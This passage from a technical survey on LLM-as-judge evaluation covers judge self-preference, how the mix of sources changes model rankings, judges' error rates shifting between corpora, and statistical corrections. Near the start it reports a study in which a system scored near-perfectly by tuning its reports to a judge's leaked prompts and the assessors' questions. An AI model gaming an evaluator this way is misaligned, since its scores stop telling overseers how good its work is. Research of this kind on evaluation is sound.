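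*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of leak on a task where systems write reports with citations. For each of 19 requests, assessors working without an LLM had written questions that a good report should answer. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B then checked each report for the answers. The team built a system that could filter its own sentences with the judge's prompts or write its report around the assessors' questions. It reached near-perfect scores when such elements of the evaluation leaked or were predictable. In one case, the system generated an assessor's question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff, without having been given it. Human-written criteria therefore offer limited protection if an LLM applies them and developers can guess them.

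### Tests of rankers and judges

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether LLM judges favour search systems that use LLMs. They took the top 100 passages that BM25 found for each query in two earlier TREC collections, and re-ranked them with several LLMs. For comparison they built "oracle" rankings by sorting the same passages by their human labels, and made worse versions by swapping good results with bad ones. These are some of the NDCG scores for 2019:

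| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with best and worst results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Re-ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Re-ranked by RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Both oracles scored above every LLM ranker under human labels and below every one under Gemini's. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a clear bias towards LLM rankers. But the oracles are circular too, because they copy the human labels just as the re-ranked TREC runs copied UMBRELA's, so they would do well under human labels of any quality. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it copies neither labeller. Its score rose by 0.206 when Gemini's labels replaced the human ones, while the seven LLM rankers' scores rose by 0.185 to 0.214. The LLM rankers had less room to gain, but these figures give little sign that the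 judge favoured them over BM25. The experiment shows more clearly that a ranking built from one labeller's labels can look much worse under another's.

The oracles are useful for testing whether a judge can detect small differences. With people's labels, the differences between all six versions were statistically significant. The three larger Gemini judges ordered the versions with a tau of 0.87 on the 2020 queries but 0.60 on the 2019 ones. These ordering errors cannot come from a preference for LLM rankers, because no LLM produced the rankings.

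In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight existing re-rankers from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1) as judges. The re-rankers did as well as UMBRELA or better in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels. On the 2022 queries, for example, one Rank1 model ordered the submitted runs with a tau of 0.94, against 0.91 for UMBRELA. This supports Clarke and Dietz's view that a relevance judge is simply another ranking system.

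The same judges tended to score their own rankings highest, followed by those of other models in their family. The smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each placed itself first and the other second. A high tau on a large set of runs therefore does not show that a judge is reliable when it is one of the models being compared.

The evidence for self-preference is weaker in some cases than in others. On the 2019 queries, human labels also put the two RankLLaMA models in the first two places, so only their order was in doubt. Human labels placed the three Rank1 models below the other five re-rankers in all three years examined. But people had labelled only 71% to 88% of the passages in Rank1's top tens, compared with about 95% or more for the others, and unlabelled passages count as irrelevant. Rank1's top tens may have included relevant passages that no assessor had seen. If so, the high scores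 Rank1 gave its own rankings were partly justified, and the human labels scored them too low.

Judges can also have difficulty ranking the best systems when those systems weren't built from the judge's labels. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) compared human and GPT-4 labels on five years of TREC runs. Tau between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.90 on NDCG, but agreement was generally lower on measures that weight the top places more heavily, and a few runs moved by more than 40 places. With equal numbers of queries, GPT-4's labels produced a significant difference in 36% to 67% of the pairs of runs that human labels did not separate.

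However, people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. Two groups of people labelling different queries would also produce somewhat different rankings, so these figures overstate the effect of changing the labeller.

### The ceiling on what labels can measure

Soboroff (2024) argues more generally against judge labels in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-authored the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, argues that retrieving documents and assessing them are the same task, since both consist of predicting which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as the answer key and measures how closely another set matches it.

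No system can score higher than the answer key. If a new system ranks a relevant document highly but the key wrongly marks it as irrelevant, the system loses points for a correct decision. If an LLM wrote the key, a system that copies the LLM gets a perfect score and beats any system that judges relevance better than the LLM does. Soboroff expects newer models to look worse than older ones for this reason.

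He had seen an extreme version in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced TREC's labels with random ones. They took the documents that the competing systems had retrieved and marked a random sample as relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that scores based on such labels measure how much a system resembles the others. The best systems do badly because they find relevant documents that the others miss.

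The ceiling limits scores but does not by itself reverse rankings, because key errors that are unrelated to the systems' errors only narrow the gaps between scores. Against a two-label key that is right on 84% of items, systems that are truly right on 95% and 90% would score about 81% and 77%. But a system that copies the key scores 100% and ranks first, although it is right on only 84% of items. Rankings are distorted mainly by systems that share the key's errors, so Soboroff's prediction about newer models holds only when the older models resemble the judge closely enough.

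Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a ceiling. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor would score less than perfectly against the first one's labels. A system that was better than people at the task would lose points wherever it disagreed with the assessors, so he regards claims of superhuman performance on such benchmarks as measurement error. He makes an exception for tests such as standardised exams, where the people who take the test do not supply the correct answers.

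If both kinds of label have a ceiling, human labels need some other justification. For search, Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can determine whether a document is useful to people. Human errors are also less likely to end up in the systems under test, because any developer can run a public judge on every document and build the results into a system, but cannot do the same with NIST's assessors. This advantage shrinks when developers train on labels from the same assessors, because a system can learn their habits too.

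Soboroff accepts an LLM-written answer key in one case, when the judge assesses relevance better than the systems it scores. Evaluators could fine-tune a judge on human labels for the test queries and withhold those labels from developers. The judge could then measure systems built on the original, untuned model. Its advantage would last only until a stronger model appeared or the human labels entered another model's training data.

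## How the mix of sources decides which model comes first

Two evaluation sets can rank models differently even if a judge and a group of people would agree on every label, because the sets may contain different kinds of text, or the same kinds in different proportions. For example, a developer might build a large validation set mostly from AI assistants' answers, which are quick to generate, and have people label a smaller gold set of mostly forum posts.

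A model's score on a mixed set is the average of its scores on the individual sources, weighted by each source's share of the items:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each w is a source's share and each s is the model's accuracy on that source. Take a new pair of models, again called A and B. A is better on assistant answers and B is better on forum posts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on assistant answers | 90% | 80% |
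| Accuracy on forum posts | 60% | 75% |
| Score with 80% assistant answers, 20% forum posts | 84% | 79% |
| Score with 60% assistant answers, 40% forum posts | 78% | 78% |
| Score with 30% assistant answers, 70% forum posts | 69% | 76.5% |

If w is the share of assistant answers, A's lead in percentage points is 10w − 15(1 − w), or 25w − 15. The lead is zero when w is 0.6, so A comes first if more than 60% of the set is assistant answers, and B comes first if less than 60% is. Moving from the 80/20 mix to the 30/70 mix lowers A's score by 15 points and B's by 2.5.

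With any number of sources, the lead changes by:

change in lead = sum over sources of (change in share × lead on that source)

If A leads on every source, it leads under any weighting, because a weighted average of positive leads is positive. If each model leads on at least one source, each comes first under some mix. Changing the mix can change the order only if the gap between the models differs between sources, so a source's difficulty alone does not reorder them. If forum posts were 20 points harder for both models, a larger share of them would lower both scores equally.

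This assumes that accuracy on each source stays the same when that source's share changes. New posts from a different forum might break that assumption, in which case it is best to treat them as a new source.

### Simpson's paradox

The reversal between A and B resembles Simpson's paradox but has a different cause. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the paradox as a conflict between comparing two candidates on aggregate performance and comparing them case by case. In model evaluation, the paradox can arise when the two models are tested on different mixes of texts.

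Suppose model C is 85% accurate on assistant answers and 55% accurate on forum posts, 5 points below A on each. If assistant answers make up 20% of A's test set and 80% of C's, A scores 66% and C scores 79%. C appears to be 13 points better, although A would lead by 5 points on any shared mix. This could happen if a company compared models on live traffic and each model had different users, or if a developer compared scores from two papers that filtered the same data differently.

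Scoring both models on the same texts, or using the same source weights for both, removes Simpson's paradox. The choice between A and B still depends on which texts matter more, because each model is better on some of them.

### Leaving out a source

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case that closely resembles A and B. It tested 12 models on how urgently a person with a medical problem needed care, using a four-level scale from monitoring it at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The cases came from five sources. Emergency physicians labelled most of them and the rest kept labels from the original datasets, so the labeller was nearly constant. The accuracy figures cover 527 clear cases, for which the reference was a single level.

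| Source | Cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (conversations with an AI assistant) | 250 | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| Reddit (posts to a medical forum) | 180 | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Three smaller sources combined | 97 | 71% | 74% |
| All clear cases | 527 | 79.3% | 78.0% |

In a set made up of only HealthBench and Reddit cases, Gemini would lead if HealthBench supplied more than 47% of the cases, and GPT-5-mini would lead otherwise. This is partly because Gemini leans towards urgent answers, which helps it on sources with many emergencies. Three-quarters of the HealthBench cases were emergencies, compared with just under a quarter of the Reddit cases. Gemini recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies in the whole set, but it overestimated the urgency of 18% of all cases. GPT-5-mini overestimated only 5.5% and underestimated 16.5%.

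Linzmayer and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after leaving out each source in turn. Without Reddit, eight of the 66 pairs among the twelve models changed order, and GPT-5-mini fell from third place to eighth. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 78.0% to 77.8%. The models that passed it had scored lower on Reddit than on the other sources, so removing Reddit raised their accuracy. Even in eighth place, GPT-5-mini had only about 11 fewer correct answers out of 347 than the new third-placed model.

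Leaving out HealthBench reversed the order of five pairs of models, while leaving out any one of the three smaller sources reversed only one. The smaller sources can still rank models differently from the full set. On the largest of them, 44 clinical vignettes, GPT-4.1 came first and Claude Opus 4.7, the overall leader, came fourth. But those vignettes make up only 8% of the clear cases, too few to change the overall order much or to rank closely matched models reliably on their own.

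Some comparisons in this benchmark do not depend on the mix. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all five sources, so no reweighting could put Sonnet ahead. Opus also stayed first whichever source Linzmayer and colleagues left out. On HealthBench alone, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus by 1.3 points, or about three cases.

### Reweighting subjects and benchmarks

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines, on a larger scale, the effect of changing the mix. It describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which every question is labelled by subject. The experiment varies the mix of subjects rather than text sources, but the arithmetic is the same.

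The experiment tested 15 open-weight models on English questions. It used 100 sets of 1,000 questions for each of four mixes: random sampling, sampling stratified by subject, and the subject distributions of Chatbot Arena and of MixEval, another general benchmark. Between mixes, a model's average accuracy varied by a mean of 3.39 points, and by 4.95 points for the most affected model. A shift shared by all the models would not change their order, so the ranks are more informative.

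The experiment compared each model's ranks under one mix with its ranks under another. Fifteen models and six pairs of mixes give 90 comparisons, of which 48 (53.3%) showed a statistically significant difference. With 100 simulated sets per mix, a test can detect quite small shifts in rank, so this result shows that the mix often affects a model's rank, but not that models typically move far. The paper acknowledges that a leaderboard's overall structure can stay intact when the mix changes.

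The reversals were more frequent when the paper compared single subjects. Between science questions and questions about art and sports, 29.5% of model pairs changed order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.41. These two sets are the extremes because each puts all the weight on one subject, and any mix of the two would fall somewhere between them.

Benchmarks with similar purposes can differ considerably in their mix of subjects. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's requests, but more than half of both MixEval and MMLU. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are about science and technology. If a model does worse on the Korean test than on the English one, the difference in subjects may be part of the reason, along with the language.

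In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tested how much the choice of benchmark weights affects which model ranks first. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 4,576 models by combining their scores on six benchmarks with equal weights. Sha and Zhao replaced these with 10,000 random sets of weights. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials. When one or two benchmarks could dominate the combined score, it changed in 63%.

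First place is the part of a ranking that changes most easily, especially with thousands of competitors, so these percentages are weak evidence about the rest of the leaderboard. Removing one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, produced a ranking with a tau of 0.946 against the original, so fewer than 3% of model pairs changed order, but the original leader fell to fourth. That change matters much more to a developer who simply adopts the top model than to one who wants to separate strong models from weak ones.

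The effect of the weights also depends on which models are being compared. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the leaderboard's maths benchmark, MATH, and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64. Models in that subset that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on the other, so moving weight between the two would change the ranking much more.

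Sha and Zhao call this change of sign a Simpson's paradox caused by model size. The groups that differ here are of models, not texts. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.625 in the subset and 0.32 in the full population after adjusting for it. Whatever the cause, a ranking that is stable across a wide range of models may be unstable among the few a developer is considering.

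### Rankings that survive a change of source

The best evidence that rankings can survive a change of source comes from an older experiment that replaced the source completely. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains Wikipedia passages, questions about them and answers that crowd workers marked in the text. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure with passages from *The New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, keeping the same instructions, interface and worker qualifications. They built a new Wikipedia set as a control, and scores on it differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average. The larger drops on the other sets therefore came mainly from the texts.

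Miller and colleagues ran about 100 models on the new sets and scored them by F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer, relative to the length of both. To compare the models with humans, they also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. R² is the share of the variation in the models' new scores that a linear function of their original scores explains.

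| New source | Average drop for models | Average drop for people | R² | New rank of XLNet, originally first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 34th |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 21st |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 5th |

Scores fell sharply on two of the three sources, but most models stayed near their original rank. Eight of the original top ten stayed in the top ten on *The New York Times*, and eight did on Reddit. Nearly all the models were trained on the same Wikipedia-based dataset, which may be why the new sources affected them similarly. In terms of the formula, difficulty varied greatly between sources, while one model's lead over another varied much less.

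XLNet, a language model from 2019, was the main exception. Its F1 fell by more than 10 points on *The New York Times*, while a close variant lost about two. The share of XLNet's answers that exactly matched a reference fell by about 40 points, so many of its answers probably contained the right words but started or ended in the wrong place. A developer who picked the top model on Wikipedia would have picked XLNet, the model with the least typical weakness. Delphi, originally fourth, came first on both *The New York Times* and Reddit. It had trained on five other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD.

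The models in this experiment also covered an unusually wide range, from 54.7 to 95.1 F1 on the original test. Most pairs were far enough apart that a difference of a few points between sources could not reverse their order. A high R² across such a range is weak evidence that two models a point apart would keep the same order from one source to another.

More recent evidence of stability comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI systems fix real problems in software projects. Each project's code repository is a source. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined in *SOTA or Luck?* how firmly the tasks establish the ranking. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 repositories, and re-ranked 173 systems each time. They then identified a leading group of systems whose plausible ranks all included the same position.

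When Xu and colleagues drew tasks from the whole pool, so that the repository mix varied by chance, the leading group contained 13 systems. When they fixed each repository's share, it contained 12. Across five versions of SWE-bench, the two methods' leading groups never differed by more than one system. Chance variation in the mix therefore adds little to the uncertainty about which systems lead. But both methods have practically the same mix on average, so the experiment does not show how doubling one repository's share or leaving that repository out would affect which systems lead.

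In a third test, Xu and colleagues shifted the results for all tasks from a repository together, as might happen if those tasks shared some difficulty. The leading group on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 13 systems to four. Xu and colleagues treat this as a stress test because there are only 12 repositories. The group may also have shrunk partly because this test used the scores on all 500 tasks instead of noisier samples of 268. The result is a reason to examine scores by repository, but not strong evidence that only four systems are in contention.

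### Choosing the weights

Each source should be weighted by its share of the texts the model will handle in use. If a moderation tool will process 70% forum posts and 30% assistant answers, the developer should choose model B, even if the validation set contained 80% assistant answers.

A benchmark's mix of sources often results from how its creators assembled it. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that their overall accuracy describes the cases they released, not the people who would use such a system. Their accuracy calculation also left out cases on which physicians disagreed substantially, including more than a third of those from Reddit. Reddit's share fell from 40% of all cases to 34% of the clear ones, while HealthBench's rose from 40% to 47%. Removing disputed items from other gold sets may similarly reduce the share of the sources where people disagree most.

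Giving every source equal weight is not neutral either. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning benchmark BBH ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights count nearly the same information twice.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* shows how choosing weights for a specific use can change model rankings. For an English legal chatbot, the paper selected questions that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B led on a general set stratified by subject, but the smaller Qwen3-30B led on the legal set. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the general and specialised sets had the same leader, but the rest of the top five changed. The paper gives no margins of error for these rankings, so the change at the top of the legal list could be partly due to chance. The examples still show how a developer can state the intended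 use before comparing models.

Developers should fix the weights before they see the scores, because otherwise they may be able to choose weights that make their preferred model win. Sha and Zhao's random weights put 23 different models in first place, and the developer of any of them could have defended the favourable weights afterwards. Developers can estimate each source's share from usage logs or a small pilot. If no single estimate is reliable, they can state a range and check whether the order changes within it. B leads A whenever forum posts exceed 40%, so B leads throughout a range of 60% to 80%, but the order changes within a range of 30% to 50%.

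When the source of each text is known in advance, the developer may be able to use both models. Sending assistant answers to A and forum posts to B would give 79.5% accuracy on the 30/70 mix, 3 percentage points higher than B alone.

Developers can apply new weights to an existing set without labelling anything, provided they have kept the score for each source and the set contains every source they need. However, the reweighted score is less precise. Suppose the set has 800 assistant answers and 200 forum posts. B's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points under the original 80/20 mix and about 2.2 points under the 30/70 mix, because most of the weight now rests on the 200 forum posts. Labelling more forum posts would reduce this error.

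Reweighting also does not change the labels. If a judge labelled the examples and was less accurate on forum posts, giving those posts more weight would also give more weight to its errors on them. If the two sets also had different labellers, the developer would have to estimate the source effect and the labeller effect together.

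## Judge error rates that change between corpora

A judge's sensitivity and specificity are averages over the texts used to measure them. Suppose a judge correctly rejects 80% of bad assistant answers but only 40% of bad forum posts. If three-quarters of the bad texts in a set are assistant answers and the rest are forum posts, its specificity is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.70. If only one-quarter are assistant answers, it is 0.50. The judge hasn't changed, but a developer who measured its specificity on the first set would overestimate it on the second. A new corpus may also contain kinds of text that nobody has tested the judge on.

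### A validated judge on new stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the fiction study in which a judge almost always preferred the reasoning model, first checked that judge against readers' ratings of 97 older stories. The stories included human writing from Reddit and the output of language models from 2023, and the ratings covered five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity. The study used a fifth of the stories as examples for the judge's prompts and the rest to find the best combination of model and prompt for each quality. The resulting judge's scores correlated at 0.644 with readers' average ratings, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier GPT-4o judge.

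The judge then scored 60 new pairs of stories. For each pair, a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company each wrote a story from the same premise. Seven students of English or psychology chose between the same stories without knowing which model wrote which.

| Reasoning model and its opponent | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
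|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because one counts votes and the other counts pairs. For example, if four of the seven readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, that model would have received 57% of the votes, and a judge that always chose its story would have matched the majority on every pair. The readers did not vote that way, and on the DeepSeek pairs the judge's overall preference agreed with theirs only 30% of the time.

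Readers also disagreed with one another, with an alpha of only 0.07 averaged over the questions, so their votes are not enough to establish which model writes better. The judge's preference was still much more one-sided than theirs. In all three comparisons, its figure was above the 95% confidence interval for the readers' votes.

Part of the explanation may be that the old stories varied more in quality. A correlation falls when the texts become more alike in quality, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. If the spread in quality halved and the judge's random errors did not change, a correlation of 0.644 would fall to about 0.39. But random errors would not favour one side in 59 of 60 pairs, so the judge must also have rewarded something that the reasoning models' stories had in common. Sentence length may account for some of this in the GPT pairs, but the DeepSeek models' sentences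 were similar in length.

The original correlation was probably also somewhat too high, because it was measured on the same stories used to choose the judge's set-up. Testing the judge on other stories from the old collection would have corrected that, but it could not have measured how the judge treats reasoning models, since the collection predated them.

### Texts from newer models

Judges trained for the task have a similar problem. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to choose the correct one of two answers to an olympiad-style maths problem. The problems have known answers, so disagreement among human labellers cannot affect the results. Both answers in each pair came from the same model. The older models solved about 25% of the problems and the newer ones about 45%.

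Singh and colleagues trained judges using each combination of three base models and three training methods. In all nine cases, a judge trained on older models' answers was less accurate on newer models' answers. In eight of the nine, a judge trained on the newer answers was more accurate on those than on the older ones, so the mismatch between training and test answers mattered, even if newer answers are also harder to judge.

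Retraining the judges on the newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points and left their accuracy on the older ones about the same. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from familiar models.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, measured how one judge's errors depend on which model wrote the text. HateBench is a collection of model-written texts about 34 identity groups, which people have labelled as hateful or not. GPT-5-mini labelled the same texts and disagreed with people on 13.6% of them. Becker and colleagues then generated new texts and checked the judge's labels on 100 from each of nine models. These are the mismatch rates they give by model:

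| Model that wrote the texts | Original texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 28.9% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 17% |
| Dolly | 16.5% | 22% |
| Vicuna | 7.0% | not given |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | not included | 0% |

The judge mislabelled roughly 18% of the original texts that people considered harmless and 8% of those they considered hateful. OPT wrote mostly harmless texts and GPT-3.5 mostly hateful ones, so their mismatch rates would differ even if the judge had the same error rates on both models' texts. But the error rates from the original texts would produce mismatches of about 16% for OPT and 11% for GPT-3.5, while the actual rates were 28.9% and 6.2%. The judge's error rates must therefore depend on the source of the text.

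The same mismatch rate can also come from different errors. On the new texts, every GPT-4 mismatch was a reply that people labelled a refusal and the judge labelled harmless content. The original collection contained no refusals, so its 16.7% mismatch rate must have come from other errors. The zeros for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS are weak evidence of the judge's ability, since both models refused more than 80% of the prompts and wrote nothing that the judge labelled hateful.

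Safety evaluation is a more extreme case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-verified labels and found that judges' accuracy often fell to near chance on texts unlike those used to validate the judges, even though earlier work had found that judges agreed closely with people.

### Correcting a judge's score

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, it can remove their effect from the score. Let θ be the true share of positive items, such as correct answers, and p the share that the judge marks positive. Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge marks a share q1 of the positive items as positive, along with a share 1 − q0 of the negative ones:

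p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, a smaller set of items labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers (q1 = 0.9), rejects 70% of bad ones (q0 = 0.7), and marks 60% of a model's answers correct. The corrected estimate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.50. The uncorrected score is 10 points too high because the judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad answers but wrongly rejects only 10% of the good ones.

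Suppose that the judge's specificity on this corpus is really 0.5. The true share is then (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25, so the corrected score of 0.50 is twice what it should be. With 200 calibration labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, and a very large judge-labelled set, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.59. This interval excludes the true share because it accounts for chance variation in the estimates of q0 and q1, but not for a difference between the corpora.

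Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People label a small random sample of the items, the judge labels all of them, and the developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's mean score + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the human-labelled sample

Suppose the judge marks 60% of a large set correct, and on a human-labelled sample it marks 58% correct while people mark 50% correct. The estimate for the large set is then 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.58), or 0.52. This method does not need separate error rates for good and bad answers, and it also works for scores on a scale. It assumes the human-labelled sample comes from the same distribution as the other items, so that the average difference between human and judge scores is the same for both.

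### What has to carry over

Lee and colleagues conclude that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains unbiased when the calibration and test sets have different distributions, while prediction-powered inference does not. This is true when the share of correct answers differs between the sets but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not, as in their simulation. There, the share of correct answers ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set and stayed at 50% in the test set.

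The next example shows why that condition matters. In the old corpus, people mark 75% of answers correct, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. The judge also marks 75% correct, because its two kinds of error cancel out. A developer uses human labels from this corpus to correct the judge's scores on two new ones:

| What changes in the new corpus | True share correct | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered |
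|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer good answers, same error rates | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Fewer good answers, and specificity falls to 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 60% |

In the first case the Rogan-Gladen estimate is right, as Lee and colleagues say, and prediction-powered inference is wrong because the judge's errors no longer cancel. In the second case both are wrong. If people instead labelled a random sample from each new corpus, both methods would be right on average in both cases, except for a small bias in the Rogan-Gladen estimate when the sample is small.

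Lee and colleagues assume that error rates are stable because developers normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. HateBench shows that this is not enough, since GPT-5-mini's error rates differed between writers even though its instructions stayed the same. Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption, that error rates may depend on features such as length if they do so in the same way in both sets. To use it, a developer has to know which features affect the error rates.

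A change in the judge's error rates may not show in its output. The judge marks 60% of the answers correct in both of the new corpora above, although twice as many are actually correct in one as in the other. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this point in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, for judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. Without further assumptions, no method with labels only from the old corpus can guarantee accurate probabilities on the new one.

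Afrin and Shihab also tested how well such corrections transfer between tasks. They took formulas that adjust a judge's stated probabilities, fitted them on one of eight tasks, such as maths, coding or summarisation, and applied them to another. A two-parameter formula fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a one-parameter formula fitted on just 16 labels from the new task. Some of the difference may come from the formulas themselves. The labels also came mostly from fixed rules, not people, and each test had only 24 items. Still, the result suggests that even a few labels from the new corpus can be more useful than a correction from an old one. The difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers only weakly predicted whether a correction would transfer.

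Old labels remain useful if the corpora differ only in their mix of sources. A developer can calculate the average human-minus-judge difference for each source, then weight these averages by each source's share of the new corpus. This requires human labels from every source, and the average difference within each source must be the same in both corpora. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing prediction-powered methods have no general way to handle such a change in the mix of inputs, and proposes extensions that can handle it.

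### Correcting a ranking

Correcting a ranking requires the judge's error rates on each model separately. If a developer applies the same q0 and q1 to two models, the correction only divides the judge-based gap by q0 + q1 − 1, the factor by which a judge with the same error rates on both models shrinks the gap. So if a better-than-chance judge has ranked the wrong model first, that model stays first with a larger lead.

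In the earlier example, the judge's sensitivity was 89% on model A's answers and 94% on model B's, while its specificity was 67% on A's and 54% on B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 79% | 83% |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both models | 82% | 89% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 82% | 77% |
| Human score | 82% | 77% |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Lee and colleagues' result might encourage developers to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, which would save many human labels. Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The questions have known answers, so the true difference between the models is known. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates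 of its lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = q0 + q1 − 1. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing −12.7 by the J for Qwen's answers gives about −33, which is almost exactly the shared estimate.

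Separate error rates removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a low J makes its estimate unstable. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, and with Mistral Large the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true value. Fiedler used a version that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, so the similar overestimates with both judges may mean that the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma.

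Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but a small one does not guarantee that sharing them is safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 or 5.7 points, depending on the judge, when the models were practically level.

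A judge's errors can also differ between two sets of answers when its J is the same on both. A sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 give the same J as the two figures swapped. If a judge had the first pair of rates on one model's answers and the swapped pair on another's, and each model was right half the time, it would score the first model at 60% and the second at 40%. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

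Dorner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prediction-powered inference. Because a judge's average error can vary widely between models, developers have to estimate it separately for each one. For generated answers, this means paying people to label a sample from every model. Classification is cheaper because the same labels can be reused for every model. If people label 200 posts as toxic or harmless, the developer can compare those labels with each model's predictions and correct for the judge's error on that model.

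*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting judge errors for many groups at once, such as all the answers from one model family. In tests on pairwise preferences, the method reduced errors both for groups named in advance and for others. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors can be predicted from the available representation of the texts, so it might not cover a new model that triggers a different kind of error.

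### How many human labels a judge can save

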